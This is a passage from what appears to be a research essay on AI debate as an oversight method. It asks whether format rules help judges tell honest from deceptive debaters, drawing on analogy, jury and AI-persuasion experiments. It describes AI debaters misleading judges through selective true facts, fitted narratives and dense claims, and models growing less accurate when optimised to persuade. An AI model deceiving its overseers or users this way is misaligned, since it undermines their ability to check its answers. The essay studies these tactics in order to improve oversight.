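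An opposing debater can use this test as a rebuttal. In the disease example, the deceptive debater said that nobody would disbelieve a witness who is right 95 times in 100. The honest debater can answer:

> What if he reported snow in July?

This makes the reported event rarer without changing the witness's reliability, and most people immediately trust him less. The honest debater then has to add that the disease is rare too, because any analogy fails if you change it enough, and the changed version matters only if it matches the question better than the original did.

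### A worked exchange about resistors

Suppose the question is what happens to the current from a battery when somebody connects another, identical resistor in parallel with the first. The right answer is that the current rises. The deceptive debater says that it falls:

> A resistor is like a clog in a pipe. If you add another clog, the water has two obstacles to get past, so less water flows.

The honest debater points out the mismatch by varying the position of the clog:

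> That depends on where the other clog is. If it is further along the same pipe, all the water has to get past both. Here it is in a separate pipe next to the first, so no water has to get past both.

Then the honest debater offers a rival analogy:

> When a crowd is leaving a hall through a narrow gate, opening another gate beside it lets twice as many people out each minute.

The deceptive debater can use the same test on this picture:

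> If the crowd reaches the gates through one narrow corridor, another gate changes nothing.

This is a fair point about crowds. In Gentner and Gentner's comparison of the pictures, the corridor is only about ten times as wide as the gate, while a resistor typically has a million times the resistance of the wire. The honest debater can therefore end the exchange with a fact:

> The wire is that corridor, and its resistance is about a millionth of the resistor's.

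One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed changed their mind in much the same way. Picturing current as water, the person predicted less current for parallel resistors. When the interviewer suggested a crowd instead, the person quickly worked out that two gates would let through twice as many people. But the interviewer was neutral, whereas a judge has to decide which analogy fits the circuit, knowing that each comes from a debater who wants to win.

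Varying the details doesn't reliably favour the truth, because every analogy breaks down somewhere. In Gick and Holyoak's fortress story, as they admit, the mines would destroy the army, which corresponds to the rays, but in the medical problem the rays destroy the tissue. This makes no difference to the solution, yet a deceptive debater could present it as a fatal flaw. On Gentner's account, a mismatch matters if it affects the connected relations from which the answer follows, but a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not know which relations those are.

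### Does a bad analogy cost more to expose than to make?

The clog analogy takes 28 words, pointing out the mismatch takes 43, and the rival analogy takes another 25. An honest debater under a tight word limit could use a whole turn on a single comparison and have no room for the evidence. But the reply about snow in July takes only 7 words, compared with 12 for the witness analogy.

The difference lies in what the judge already knows about the familiar case. An honest debater only has to mention a report of snow in July, because most people would distrust one, but has to describe how water divides between two pipes, because few people have thought about it. Gentner and Gentner had to exclude people who answered questions about water incorrectly, because such people would carry their wrong ideas over to electricity. Honest and deceptive debaters both do best with a familiar case that the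 judge understands.

The easiest way to rebut an intuition pump is with another one. A rule that bans analogies for both sides therefore removes the rebuttal along with the analogy it answers. A length limit leaves room for both, but it favours whichever side can make its point with a case the judge already knows.

### Analogies in explanations from AI systems

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju also tested whether analogies help people use an AI system's advice. Participants decided on loan applications before and after seeing the advice. Some also saw how accurate the system was, with an analogy to explain the figure. The analogies didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

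*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested analogies on 280 people with no medical training. An imperfect AI system helped them recognise skin cancer and explained its advice through medical concepts that lay people may not know. The researchers tried comparing these concepts to everyday things. Again, the analogies did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. People did relatively better when they saw only the part of the explanation about the skin, without the everyday comparison.

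This supports a restricted format, since the plain statement helped and the comparison added nothing useful. But the result may depend on what the analogies were for. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people check whether the AI system's answer is right, and that most don't. An analogy that conveys what 80% accuracy means doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular applicant will repay a loan. The crowd at the gates is different because a person can use it to work out the answer without trusting whoever suggested it.

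Analogies written by language models may also make learners overconfident. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) tested them on high-school students learning physics and biology. The results suggested some benefit for understanding, mainly in biology. But on wave-particle duality, the idea that light and matter behave both as waves and as particles, and on a question about how the body regulates blood sugar, the students' confidence differed significantly depending on what help they had received, while their accuracy did not. Confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated throughout. The researchers describe this as overconfidence, found it even when the analogies were correct, and conclude that such analogies are not yet suitable for students working without a teacher.

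Differences in confidence on a few questions could be due to chance, and a student learning alone, unlike a debate judge, has nobody to point out where a comparison breaks down. Still, the finding matters for debate because a judge may give a probability instead of a verdict. If analogies make judges more confident without making them more accurate, the training signal gets worse even when the number of correct verdicts stays the same.

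### Who needs the analogy more

The case against a ban assumes that wrong answers often match what the judge already believes. Gentner and Gentner's circuits show that this can vary within a single topic. For the series circuits, the beginner's rule is right, so an honest debater only has to state the answer, and the deceptive debater has the explaining to do. For the parallel circuits, the positions are reversed. Under a strict ban, the deceptive debater in the exchange about resistors needs 11 words:

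> Resistors oppose current. Two of them oppose it more than one.

The honest debater would need about three times as many:

> The current through each resistor depends only on the battery's voltage and that resistor's resistance. So each carries as much current as the single resistor did. The battery supplies both, so its current doubles.

Each statement is correct for an ordinary circuit, but a judge has to know the difference between current and voltage to follow them. Gentner and Gentner report that beginners often merge the two, and one of their interviewees described volts as "the strength of the current". If the judge makes the same mistake, the ban takes away the honest debater's best argument and leaves the deceptive debater's almost intact.

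This fits the premise that honest debaters need analogies more, but only for questions where the truth conflicts with a rule of thumb, and the argument rests on one example. None of the experiments gave the same judge a sound analogy and a competing misleading one. The radiation puzzle had no opponent, and each electricity student learned only one analogy.

There is better evidence about which judges would notice the loss of analogies. Donnelly and McDaniel's *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* reports four experiments in which people learned scientific ideas from either a literal text or an analogy. People answered questions about basic details more accurately after the literal text, but they answered questions about what the ideas implied more accurately after the analogy.

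A judge who lacks only facts therefore has little to lose from a ban and may even gain. The judges who read quotations from science fiction stories lacked only facts, as did the neural network that guessed digits from a few pixels. Analogies helped when a judge lacked a concept and needed to draw inferences from it, as in the questions about the rare disease and the floating iceberg.

The honest debater may not need an analogy if the judge can check the answer directly. For example, anyone can connect another resistor to a circuit and read the current from a meter, and a verified reading would settle the dispute even if the judge didn't understand it. This works only when somebody can take a measurement that answers the question.

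In the example of the two treatments, the worse one had cured more patients because it got the milder cases. The judge could already see every record, so no further evidence would help. An honest debater could make the point with a comparison:

> A school that takes the weakest pupils can have the lowest marks in town and the best teachers.

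## Stories: jury experiments and a model of rival accounts of the same facts

The school comparison contains a small story, in which the weak pupils came first and the low marks followed. Jurors have to find a story in many more facts. Each witness describes only part of what happened, and the parts rarely come in the order the events occurred.

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story as they listen. The story links events by cause and effect and includes people's motives. Jurors fill its gaps with events that seem likely but that no witness described. They then pick the verdict that best matches the story, so the verdict depends more directly on the story than on the evidence.

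### The same facts in two orders

A year later, the two researchers published an experiment on this. 130 students listened to a recording of a murder trial, taken from a real stabbing case, and voted guilty or not guilty. Everyone heard the same evidence, but its order varied. In story order, a side's facts followed the order of events. In witness order, they came roughly as the witnesses had given them at the trial, so the students had to work out the sequence themselves.

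| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Students who voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. The first and last rows differ by 47 points, although every student heard the same facts. Students were also more confident in their verdicts when the evidence came in story order.

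This experiment changed the order of evidence for one side at a time, which was necessary to tell how much each side lost. When both sides' evidence was in story order, 59% of students voted to convict. Putting only the prosecution's evidence in witness order lowered that figure by 28 points, and putting only the defence's in witness order raised it by 19. Comparing only the two versions that treated both sides alike, at 59% and 63%, would have suggested that order hardly matters. If the two effects simply added up in log-odds, as in the model of persuasive strengths, about 53% would have convicted when both sides used witness order. The actual figure was 63%, but with only about 32 students in each group the difference could be chance.

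The experiment had no correct verdict, so it can't show whether story order favours the truth. A ban on narrative might not remove the advantage of story order, because a debater limited to bare claims could still state them in the order of events. Rules that make debaters alternate after every claim, or that limit each round to one disputed point, would break up the sequence for both sides. But they would also limit the control of the "narrative flow" that deceptive debaters gained in the physics debates.

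In experiments from 1992, the same researchers found that people who judged once, at the end of the case, behaved as the story theory predicts, while people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted it step by step. A debate judge who reports a probability after every round may therefore depend less on either side's story. The researchers also found that making a story easier or harder to build changed verdicts even though people remembered the evidence equally well. Ease of understanding may explain part of this effect. *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* reports that the 554 people in a 2021 experiment processed narratives more easily than other texts.

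### What a bare admission leaves out

Courts have to decide when one side may replace the other's account with a bare statement. In 1993, police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a brawl in which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault, a gun offence, and breaking a federal law that forbids people with serious convictions to possess guns. He had previously been convicted of an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit that he had a conviction covered by the law, so that the jury would not hear what it was for. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the record, and the jury found him guilty on all counts.

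In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's decision by five votes to four, but it first explained why prosecutors may normally refuse a defendant's offer to admit a fact instead of having it proved. "A syllogism is not a story", it wrote. The Court reasoned that one piece of evidence can bear on several questions at once, as when an account of a shooting shows who fired and also suggests why. Concrete detail also makes jurors more willing to draw the necessary inferences and to reach a hard verdict. Jurors expect certain kinds of proof, and if the charge involves a gun and nobody produces one, they may hold that against the prosecution. An admission that interrupts the testimony may also make them wonder what they are missing.

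The Court then held that this principle hardly applied to Old Chief's earlier conviction. The conviction was a matter of legal status that another court had settled long before the brawl, so leaving out its details left no gap in the story of what he did that day. The record and the admission were both fairly abstract statements, but only the record could lead jurors to reason that a man who had committed one assault had probably committed another. The trial judge should therefore have accepted the admission. The Court limited this holding to proof of a previous conviction.

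The distinction is useful for debate. A list of separate claims is enough for facts that matter by themselves, but when a fact matters because of its place in a sequence, the list leaves the judge to reconstruct that sequence. The case also suggests that, in a format that drops any claim the opponent concedes, a deceptive debater could quickly concede a damaging fact to stop the honest debater from telling the judge what it led to.

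The Court cited no experiments for its claims about jurors. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) uses the decision as the starting point for a jury research agenda.

### Fitting a story to known results

A story can hold together without being true, and someone who already knows the facts can choose a story to match them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, worked out the consequences mathematically. In their theory, the persuader and the audience see the same data. The persuader adds only an account of how the data came about, which works like this:

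1. The audience wants to know something, such as a success rate θ, and starts with some belief about it.
2. An account m states how probable the data h would be for each possible value of θ.
3. The audience averages these probabilities over its starting belief μ₀. The result, Pr(h | m) = ∫ π_m(h | θ) dμ₀(θ), is the account's fit.
4. The audience adopts the account with the best fit and updates its belief about θ as if that account were true.

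The calculation is a standard statistical test, but the audience mistakenly ignores the fact that the persuader chose the account after seeing the data.

Suppose engineers have tried a new process six times, with results fail, fail, success, fail, success, success, and the judge must estimate the chance that the seventh trial succeeds. The success rate θ has in fact been the same throughout, but the judge doesn't know it and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of this exact sequence is then ∫ θ³(1 − θ)³ dθ, or 1/140. Under this starting belief, the chance of another success after S successes in K trials is (S + 1)/(K + 2), which here is 4/8, or one half.

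The deceptive debater claims that something changed after the fourth trial. If so, the first four trials and the last two had separate success rates, both unknown. One success and three failures in that order have a probability of 1/20, and two successes in a row 1/3, which makes 1/60 for the whole sequence. Only the last two trials now matter for the forecast, so the chance of another success is 3/4. The debater could have put the change anywhere:

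| Account | Probability of the six results | Chance that the next trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (true) | 1/140 | 50% |
| A change after trial 1 | 1/120 | 57% |
| A change after trial 2 | 1/60 | 67% |
| A change after trial 3 | 1/144 | 60% |
| A change after trial 4 | 1/60 | 75% |
| A change after trial 5 | 1/120 | 67% |

Four of the five false accounts fit better than the true one. The account with a change after the fourth trial fits as well as any and gives the most optimistic forecast. A truthful debater who sticks to the constant rate is defending an account that fits worse than the best one by a factor of 2.3.

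Six trials can come out in 64 sequences, and for 56 of them at least one of the five change accounts fits better than a constant rate. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude more generally that the more random the data are, the more often a wrong account beats the right one. Someone who tells the truth about chance events has to admit that they could easily have turned out differently.

A ban on narrative would do little to stop the deceptive debater, who needs only two short claims:

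> The process changed after the fourth trial. It has not failed since.

The honest debater can reply that nothing changed, but the useful reply is an explanation:

> With only six results, you can usually split them so that the earlier trials look different from the later ones, and nobody picked the fourth trial in advance.

This reply weakens the false account without refuting it. If the judge treats the five possible places for the change as equally likely, the claim that something changed at some point still fits the facts 1.6 times better than the claim that nothing changed. To favour the truth, the judge also has to believe that such changes are uncommon. Requiring evidence for every claim would help more, because the deceptive debater would have to show that somebody altered the process. This is a reason to strictly enforce the evidence half of "bare claims and evidence".

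Later results can also expose a story of this kind, though a debate judge usually has to decide before they come in. Schwartzstein and Sunderam discuss *Good to Great*, a 2001 business bestseller in which Jim Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then described what made them special. Using the data up to that point, the account that these companies had changed fits eight times better than the account that they hadn't. With nearly 20 more years of data, it fits 25% worse.

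### Competing with someone who tells the truth

The need to fit the data limits what a persuader can achieve. For example, nobody could convince a basketball fan that a player who makes one free throw is the next LeBron James. The persuader would have to claim that only such players make free throws. But they are so rare that successful free throws would then almost never happen, and the fan knows that successful free throws are common. In general, an account that makes the data unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the best possible fit for an account leading to a given belief is 1 divided by the belief's "movement", the largest factor by which it raises the starting probability of any possibility.

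This limit is weak when the opponent must give the true account. In the six trials, the true account has a fit of 1/140, so the persuader can raise the probability of some success rates 140-fold. If the judge will consider any account at all, the persuader can put the chance of another success at 99.6%. On the account that does this, a process with a success rate above 139/140 always begins with exactly these six results, and no other process ever does. Most judges would reject this, and the theorists call it unrealistic to assume that people will consider every possible account. But even a judge who considers only accounts with a single change ends up at 75%.

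A debater defending the true conclusion does better by using whatever account leads the judge there, even a false one. Suppose this debater also wants the judge to put the next success at 50%. The debater could claim that a process with a 50% success rate was bound to produce exactly these six results, and that they become less likely the further the rate is from 50%. This is false, but it leads the judge to the same belief as the true account and fits the data 64 times better. The opposing persuader can then get the judge no higher than 77%. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. There the persuader can reach 99% against the true account but only 76% against the false one.

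The result is awkward for debate training, which rewards debaters for winning. A debater with the right answer would learn to give an explanation tidier than the truth, and the judge would reach the correct verdict but learn something false from the explanation. Word limits and quotation checks would not prevent this, since the false part is the interpretation.

When two persuaders want opposite things and the audience is open to any account, competition leaves the audience with the belief it started with. If one side moves the audience away from that belief, the other can always bring it back with an account that makes the data less surprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a jury, which returns the verdict it would have returned without hearing any evidence if all the evidence is open to interpretation. They contrast this with earlier theories of persuasion, in which rivals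 compete by disclosing information and the audience tends to learn the truth.

A debate has the same structure when the debaters must defend opposite answers. The theory predicts that arguments over ambiguous evidence help a judge who starts at 50% no more than a coin toss would, and that a judge who starts with a wrong belief keeps it. More ambiguous evidence gives a persuader more to work with, but enough evidence with only one possible reading makes persuasion impossible. This supports restricting debaters to evidence whose meaning is not in dispute, though hard questions may offer little such evidence.

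The theory assumes an audience that is unusually easy to mislead, because it never thinks of an account of its own and ignores what each persuader stands to gain. The main results also held in a version where the audience demands a better fit from biased persuaders, though this suspicion tended to make the audience respond less to all data.

### Investors and advisers

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory on people by pairing investors with advisers. Both saw whether an invented company succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that it had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent the investor three numbers: that chance, the chance under the previous chief executive, and the year of the change. Some advisers were paid more if the investor's estimate was high,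 some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisers wanted, even when everyone knew the adviser had no extra information. The better the adviser's three numbers fitted the ten results, the closer the investor's estimate came to the adviser's claim. Advisers anticipated this and adjusted the rest of the account to support the claim. For example, an adviser who wants a high estimate can move the change of chief executive to an earlier year, so that a run of good results falls under the current one.

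In another version, investors saw two accounts and chose the one they thought was closer to the truth. In the first round, one account described the process that had produced the results, and the other came from a human adviser who had read the true account. Investors had both accounts and all the data, but they chose the adviser's account 49% of the time, so they did no better than chance at picking out the true one. The 49% overstates how often investors chose a lie over the truth, since a third of the advisers earned more for accuracy and presumably sent something close to the truth.

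The later rounds come closer to testing what an honest debater needs. A computer wrote the rival account, and its claim about the current chief executive was always true. The computer chose the other two numbers to fit the results as well as possible half of the time, and at random the other half. Investors believed an account more often when it fitted better, so support for the true claim depended on the numbers presented with it. The best-fitting numbers were not necessarily the true ones, which agrees with the theory that a tidy explanation supports a true conclusion better than an accurate explanation does.

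When the rival account fitted the results well, the advisers also made their own accounts fit better and exaggerated less. This is evidence against a ban on narrative, because an honest debater with a strong account limits how far the other side can depart from the facts.

Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors, including telling them how their adviser earned money and encouraging them to assess the results themselves before reading the adviser's message. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. In February 2025 they registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, in which they ask some investors for an estimate before the advice arrives, to measure how much the advice changes it.

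People are better at rejecting accounts that are inconsistent with the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants did this remarkably well. But a deceptive debater who knows the data can avoid giving such an account, and the investors struggled to choose between two accounts that were both possible.

### The account a judge supplies

A judge who sees only the facts will make up a story anyway, so banning stories isn't necessarily best, even if rival stories mislead judges or cancel out. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that an audience without a persuader falls back on a default account. If that default is true, a persuader can only lead the audience astray. If it is wrong, even a biased account may bring the audience closer to the truth. The case for a ban therefore depends on how accurate the judge's own account is.

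In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) asked participants to look at a data set and write advice for later participants. Many mistook correlation for causation, and both they and the people who received their advice made systematic errors as a result, even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

The same researchers give the example of parents who wonder whether to ban social media. Suppose that depression makes teenagers use social media more, and that social media has no effect on depression. The two will still go together in the data, and a parent who believes that social media causes depression will expect a ban to help. A deceptive debater arguing for the ban only has to point to the correlation, which is true and which anybody can check. The honest debater has to replace the parent's story:

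> Depressed teenagers turn to their phones more. If you take the phones away, they will still be depressed.

This is an account of causes and effects, so a ban on narrative would exclude it. The honest debater might manage without it by citing teenagers who became depressed before they had phones. That fact contradicts the simplest version of the parent's story, and the experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen suggest that people notice such contradictions. But the parent can still believe that phones made the depression worse, which the fact does not rule out.

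The six trials could similarly mislead a judge. Two failures at the start and two successes at the end look like a process that is improving, and a judge may draw that conclusion without help. A ban would then do little to hinder the deceptive debater, who has nothing to add, but it would stop the honest debater from pointing out how often chance produces such a pattern. When no single fact rules out the wrong story, the honest debater has to offer the judge a better one.

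## Deceiving with claims and evidence alone: detective debates and political persuasion

The deceptive debater in the example of the six trials had to make one false claim, that the process had changed, and a reliable fact-checker would have caught it. But a debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, separates fabrication (producing false content) from omission and from pragmatic distortion (making technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis). A rule against false claims stops fabrication but not the other two.

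### Who took the necklace

Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, tested what debaters can achieve when both have to keep to the same facts. They chose four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, whom they picked because many readers of the story had thought that person guilty. The judges saw only the debate, which had three rounds with one speech per side:

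1. Each debater describes the case using facts that favour its side, without interpreting them or accusing anyone.
2. Each explains why the evidence points to its suspect and challenges other explanations.
3. Each answers the other's accusation, without adding new evidence.

Debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any.

In one story, the wealthy Eleanor Williams leaves a diamond necklace on her bed while she has guests. One guest, Fiona Duncan, takes it, and her pointed heels dent the carpet. Another guest, Colonel Barrow, is innocent, but his baggy suit has very large pockets. The honest debater can point to the heel marks, but the deceptive one can just as truthfully point to the pockets.

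The researchers generated one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include a rhetorical device, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. Four devices, two sides and two versions of each made 16 altered debates per story. Including the plain debates, there were 68 in all. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The analysis covers 369 people.

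| Device | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used more words and detail than it needed | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts it had stated first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Relied on an error in reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

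Together the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (interval 2.9 to 14.2). This estimate comes from a model in which the log-odds that a judge sides with the first speaker are α + βX, where X is 1 if the first speaker has the device, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 if neither does. With the fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the first speaker wins 69.3% of the time with the device and 52.0% of the time when the second speaker has it. The shift is half the difference between these two rates.

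No single device had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. The differences between devices could also be chance. The largest estimate, for verbosity, may partly reflect content, because the verbose side also got an extra supporting reason.

### Which side gained

For a ban, it matters whether the devices helped the honest or the deceptive debater more. Liu and colleagues don't report this for their human judges, but it can be worked out from two of their totals. Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 153 picked the culprit and 174 picked the altered side. If the altered side was honest, a judge who picked it was also right, so that judge counts in both totals or in neither. If the altered side was deceptive, each judge counts in exactly one. About half of the 297 people read each kind of debate, which gives these results:

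| Who used the device | Judges | Picked the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 72 | 51% |
| The honest debater | about 148 | 60% |
| The deceptive debater | about 149 | 43% |

A device raised accuracy by about 9 points when the honest debater used it and lowered accuracy by about 8 when the deceptive debater did. In log-odds the effects are almost identical, at 0.35 and 0.34. If they are additive, accuracy is about 51% when both sides use such devices, the same as when neither does. On these figures, banning the devices for both sides would not change accuracy. But the percentages for altered debates are uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the figure for plain debates by about 12, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for one side.

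The way the researchers selected debates could also have hidden such an advantage. Six AI models judged each altered debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already worked on at least one AI judge. The same filter applied to both sides, so if a deceptive debater needed one attempt to find an effective device and an honest debater needed ten, the finished set would not show it. The AI models' verdicts moved much further than people's, but the filter made a large effect on the models inevitable. They were right 54% of the time on plain debates, 78% when the honest side had the device and 28% when the deceptive side had it.

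The debates were also less adversarial than they look, because the unaltered side's speeches stayed the same and its rebuttal answered the plain version of the opponent's argument. A debater who had read the altered speech could have named the fallacy or put the jargon into ordinary words. The study therefore shows what a device does when the other side doesn't respond to it, and is weak evidence about whether debate can expose such devices.

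People who noticed the rhetoric were not more accurate either. Of those who read an altered debate, 30% correctly identified the biased side when asked afterwards. They agreed with that side less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%), but they were right about the culprit about as often (52% compared with 51%). A judge who distrusts rhetoric will also discount it when an honest debater uses it.

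### What selective facts did without any devices

In the plain debates, both debaters kept to the facts, explained their reasoning freely and answered each other, yet judges did no better than a coin toss. The opening speeches may well be partly responsible, because the researchers had each debater choose facts that favoured its side. The choice of a suspicious-looking innocent person may also have made judging harder. Every version used the same openings, so they can't explain the 8.6-point difference between versions. The experiment had no group that read the whole story or judged without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

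Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase. Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story had a fixed order and the honest debater spoke first in the two easier ones, so the difference may come from the stories. Running the same debates with the order reversed, as Kovařík and Carey recommend, would show which explanation is right.

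The necklace story shows how a fact can mislead. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 correctly accused Fiona, compared with 4 of the 16 who reasoned in other ways. Thirteen of those 16 considered who had the best opportunity to take the necklace. Many picked the colonel because of his pockets, and only two of the 13 were right.

A strict format would have let the deceptive debater make the same case:

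> Colonel Barrow's suit has very large pockets. Fiona Duncan's purse was in the hall closet.

Both statements are true in the story, and together they suggest that only the colonel had somewhere to hide a necklace. The honest debater could reply within the same rules:

> Pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Fiona Duncan wore pointed heels. The colonel did not.

Neither debater explains anything, and the judge still has to decide whether the pockets or the marks matter more.

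A ban on explanation would remove only some of the four devices. It would block most fallacies, because they occur in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, although a debater could still state two true events in order and let the judge assume that one caused the other. A word limit would stop verbosity. Debaters could still use jargon, since a claim in technical language is still a claim, and they could still anchor the judge by repeating their first facts, which almost any rules would allow.

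Citing physical evidence did not protect people either. Those who cited it sided with the altered debater in 31 of 45 cases, slightly more often than judges overall. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and others 46%, but most of that difference comes from the necklace story. In the quarterback story, people who relied on physical evidence were right somewhat less often than the rest.

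### Facts against stories in political persuasion

The detective study tested rhetoric added to an argument, while research on political persuasion has compared whole ways of arguing, on a much larger scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model, and in most conversations the model argued for a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in agreement between people who talked to a model arguing for a position and a control group.

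They gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The most basic was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to do one of the following:

- present plenty of facts and evidence
- share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative
- draw out the person's views before arguing
- appeal to the person's moral values
- show that other people agree

The remaining two instructions asked for the style of a parliamentary debate or offered the model a free choice of methods.

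The instruction to use facts worked best. It moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, so storytelling can't have added more than that. Instructions to appeal to moral values or to draw out the person's views first did worse than the basic instruction.

This suggests that an honest debater loses little by giving up stories, but the narratives in this experiment were personal experiences, not the accounts of cause and effect that helped the jurors. The model instructed to use facts could also still explain them. And people forming an opinion on a familiar political issue seldom need to learn a new concept first.

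The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. The researchers had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims:

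| Model | Share of claims accurate when told to use facts | Share accurate under the other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Training for persuasion had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and raised their share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 points. Debaters face similar pressure during training.

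The researchers found that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. An opponent would therefore have about seven inaccurate claims to correct instead of one.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive. Because the rise was so small, this is a weak test. The researchers also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. If the total number is what matters, a rule against false claims would do little to weaken a deceptive debater that has enough true ones to make.

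*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that models arguing about elections also persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries studied, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, so a debater's accuracy can depend on which answer it has to defend. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", according to The Good Men Project.

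### Champions against machines

After these results, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* called it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. A later experiment found that it works for humans too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for persuading people, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further.

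The researchers suspected that the models won by supplying more information. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while models wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test this, the researchers limited some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Listeners rated the limited models lower mainly on argument strength and on how much the listeners had learned.

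For both human and model persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with a listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Human persuaders who said they had relied mostly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts.

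This is the closest anyone has come to testing a length limit on persuasion outside a debate, and it suggests that such a limit works only partly. The limit cut the number of claims by two thirds but the persuasive effect by less than a third, from about 14 points to about 10. The first dozen claims evidently produced most of the effect. The limited models also made a claim about every 29 words, compared with every 52 words without the limit. A tight word limit may therefore push debaters towards lists of facts even if no rule requires them.

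The experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims causes persuasion, because the limit also slowed the models down and gave people more time to think between messages. The coached debaters are a partial check. After practising against the model that had beaten them, they made 54% more claims per conversation but gained only 1.0 point, which could be chance. That is still compatible with the theory, since they started with few claims and each additional one has a small effect.

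### What this means for a ban

If dense factual claims persuade most, a format limited to claims and evidence still allows the deceptive debater's best method. It may even strengthen that method by removing everything that competes with it for space. A word limit stopped the critics at Google DeepMind from winning by length alone, but the persuasion experiments show that a short text can still be very persuasive.

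Whether this favours the deceptive side depends on the supply of usable claims. On most questions, more facts support the right answer than the wrong one, but a tight limit can keep the honest debater from using the extra ones, as in the debates where debaters reveal one fact at a time. If false claims get through as well, the deceptive debater never runs out of claims.

These experiments can't show how the balance would turn out. Most political questions have no correct answer, so neither persuader was the honest one. Nobody argued for the other side, whereas the judges of a debate would hear both. Those judges might also know less than the people in these studies, which may matter. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

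### How well an opponent can check the claims

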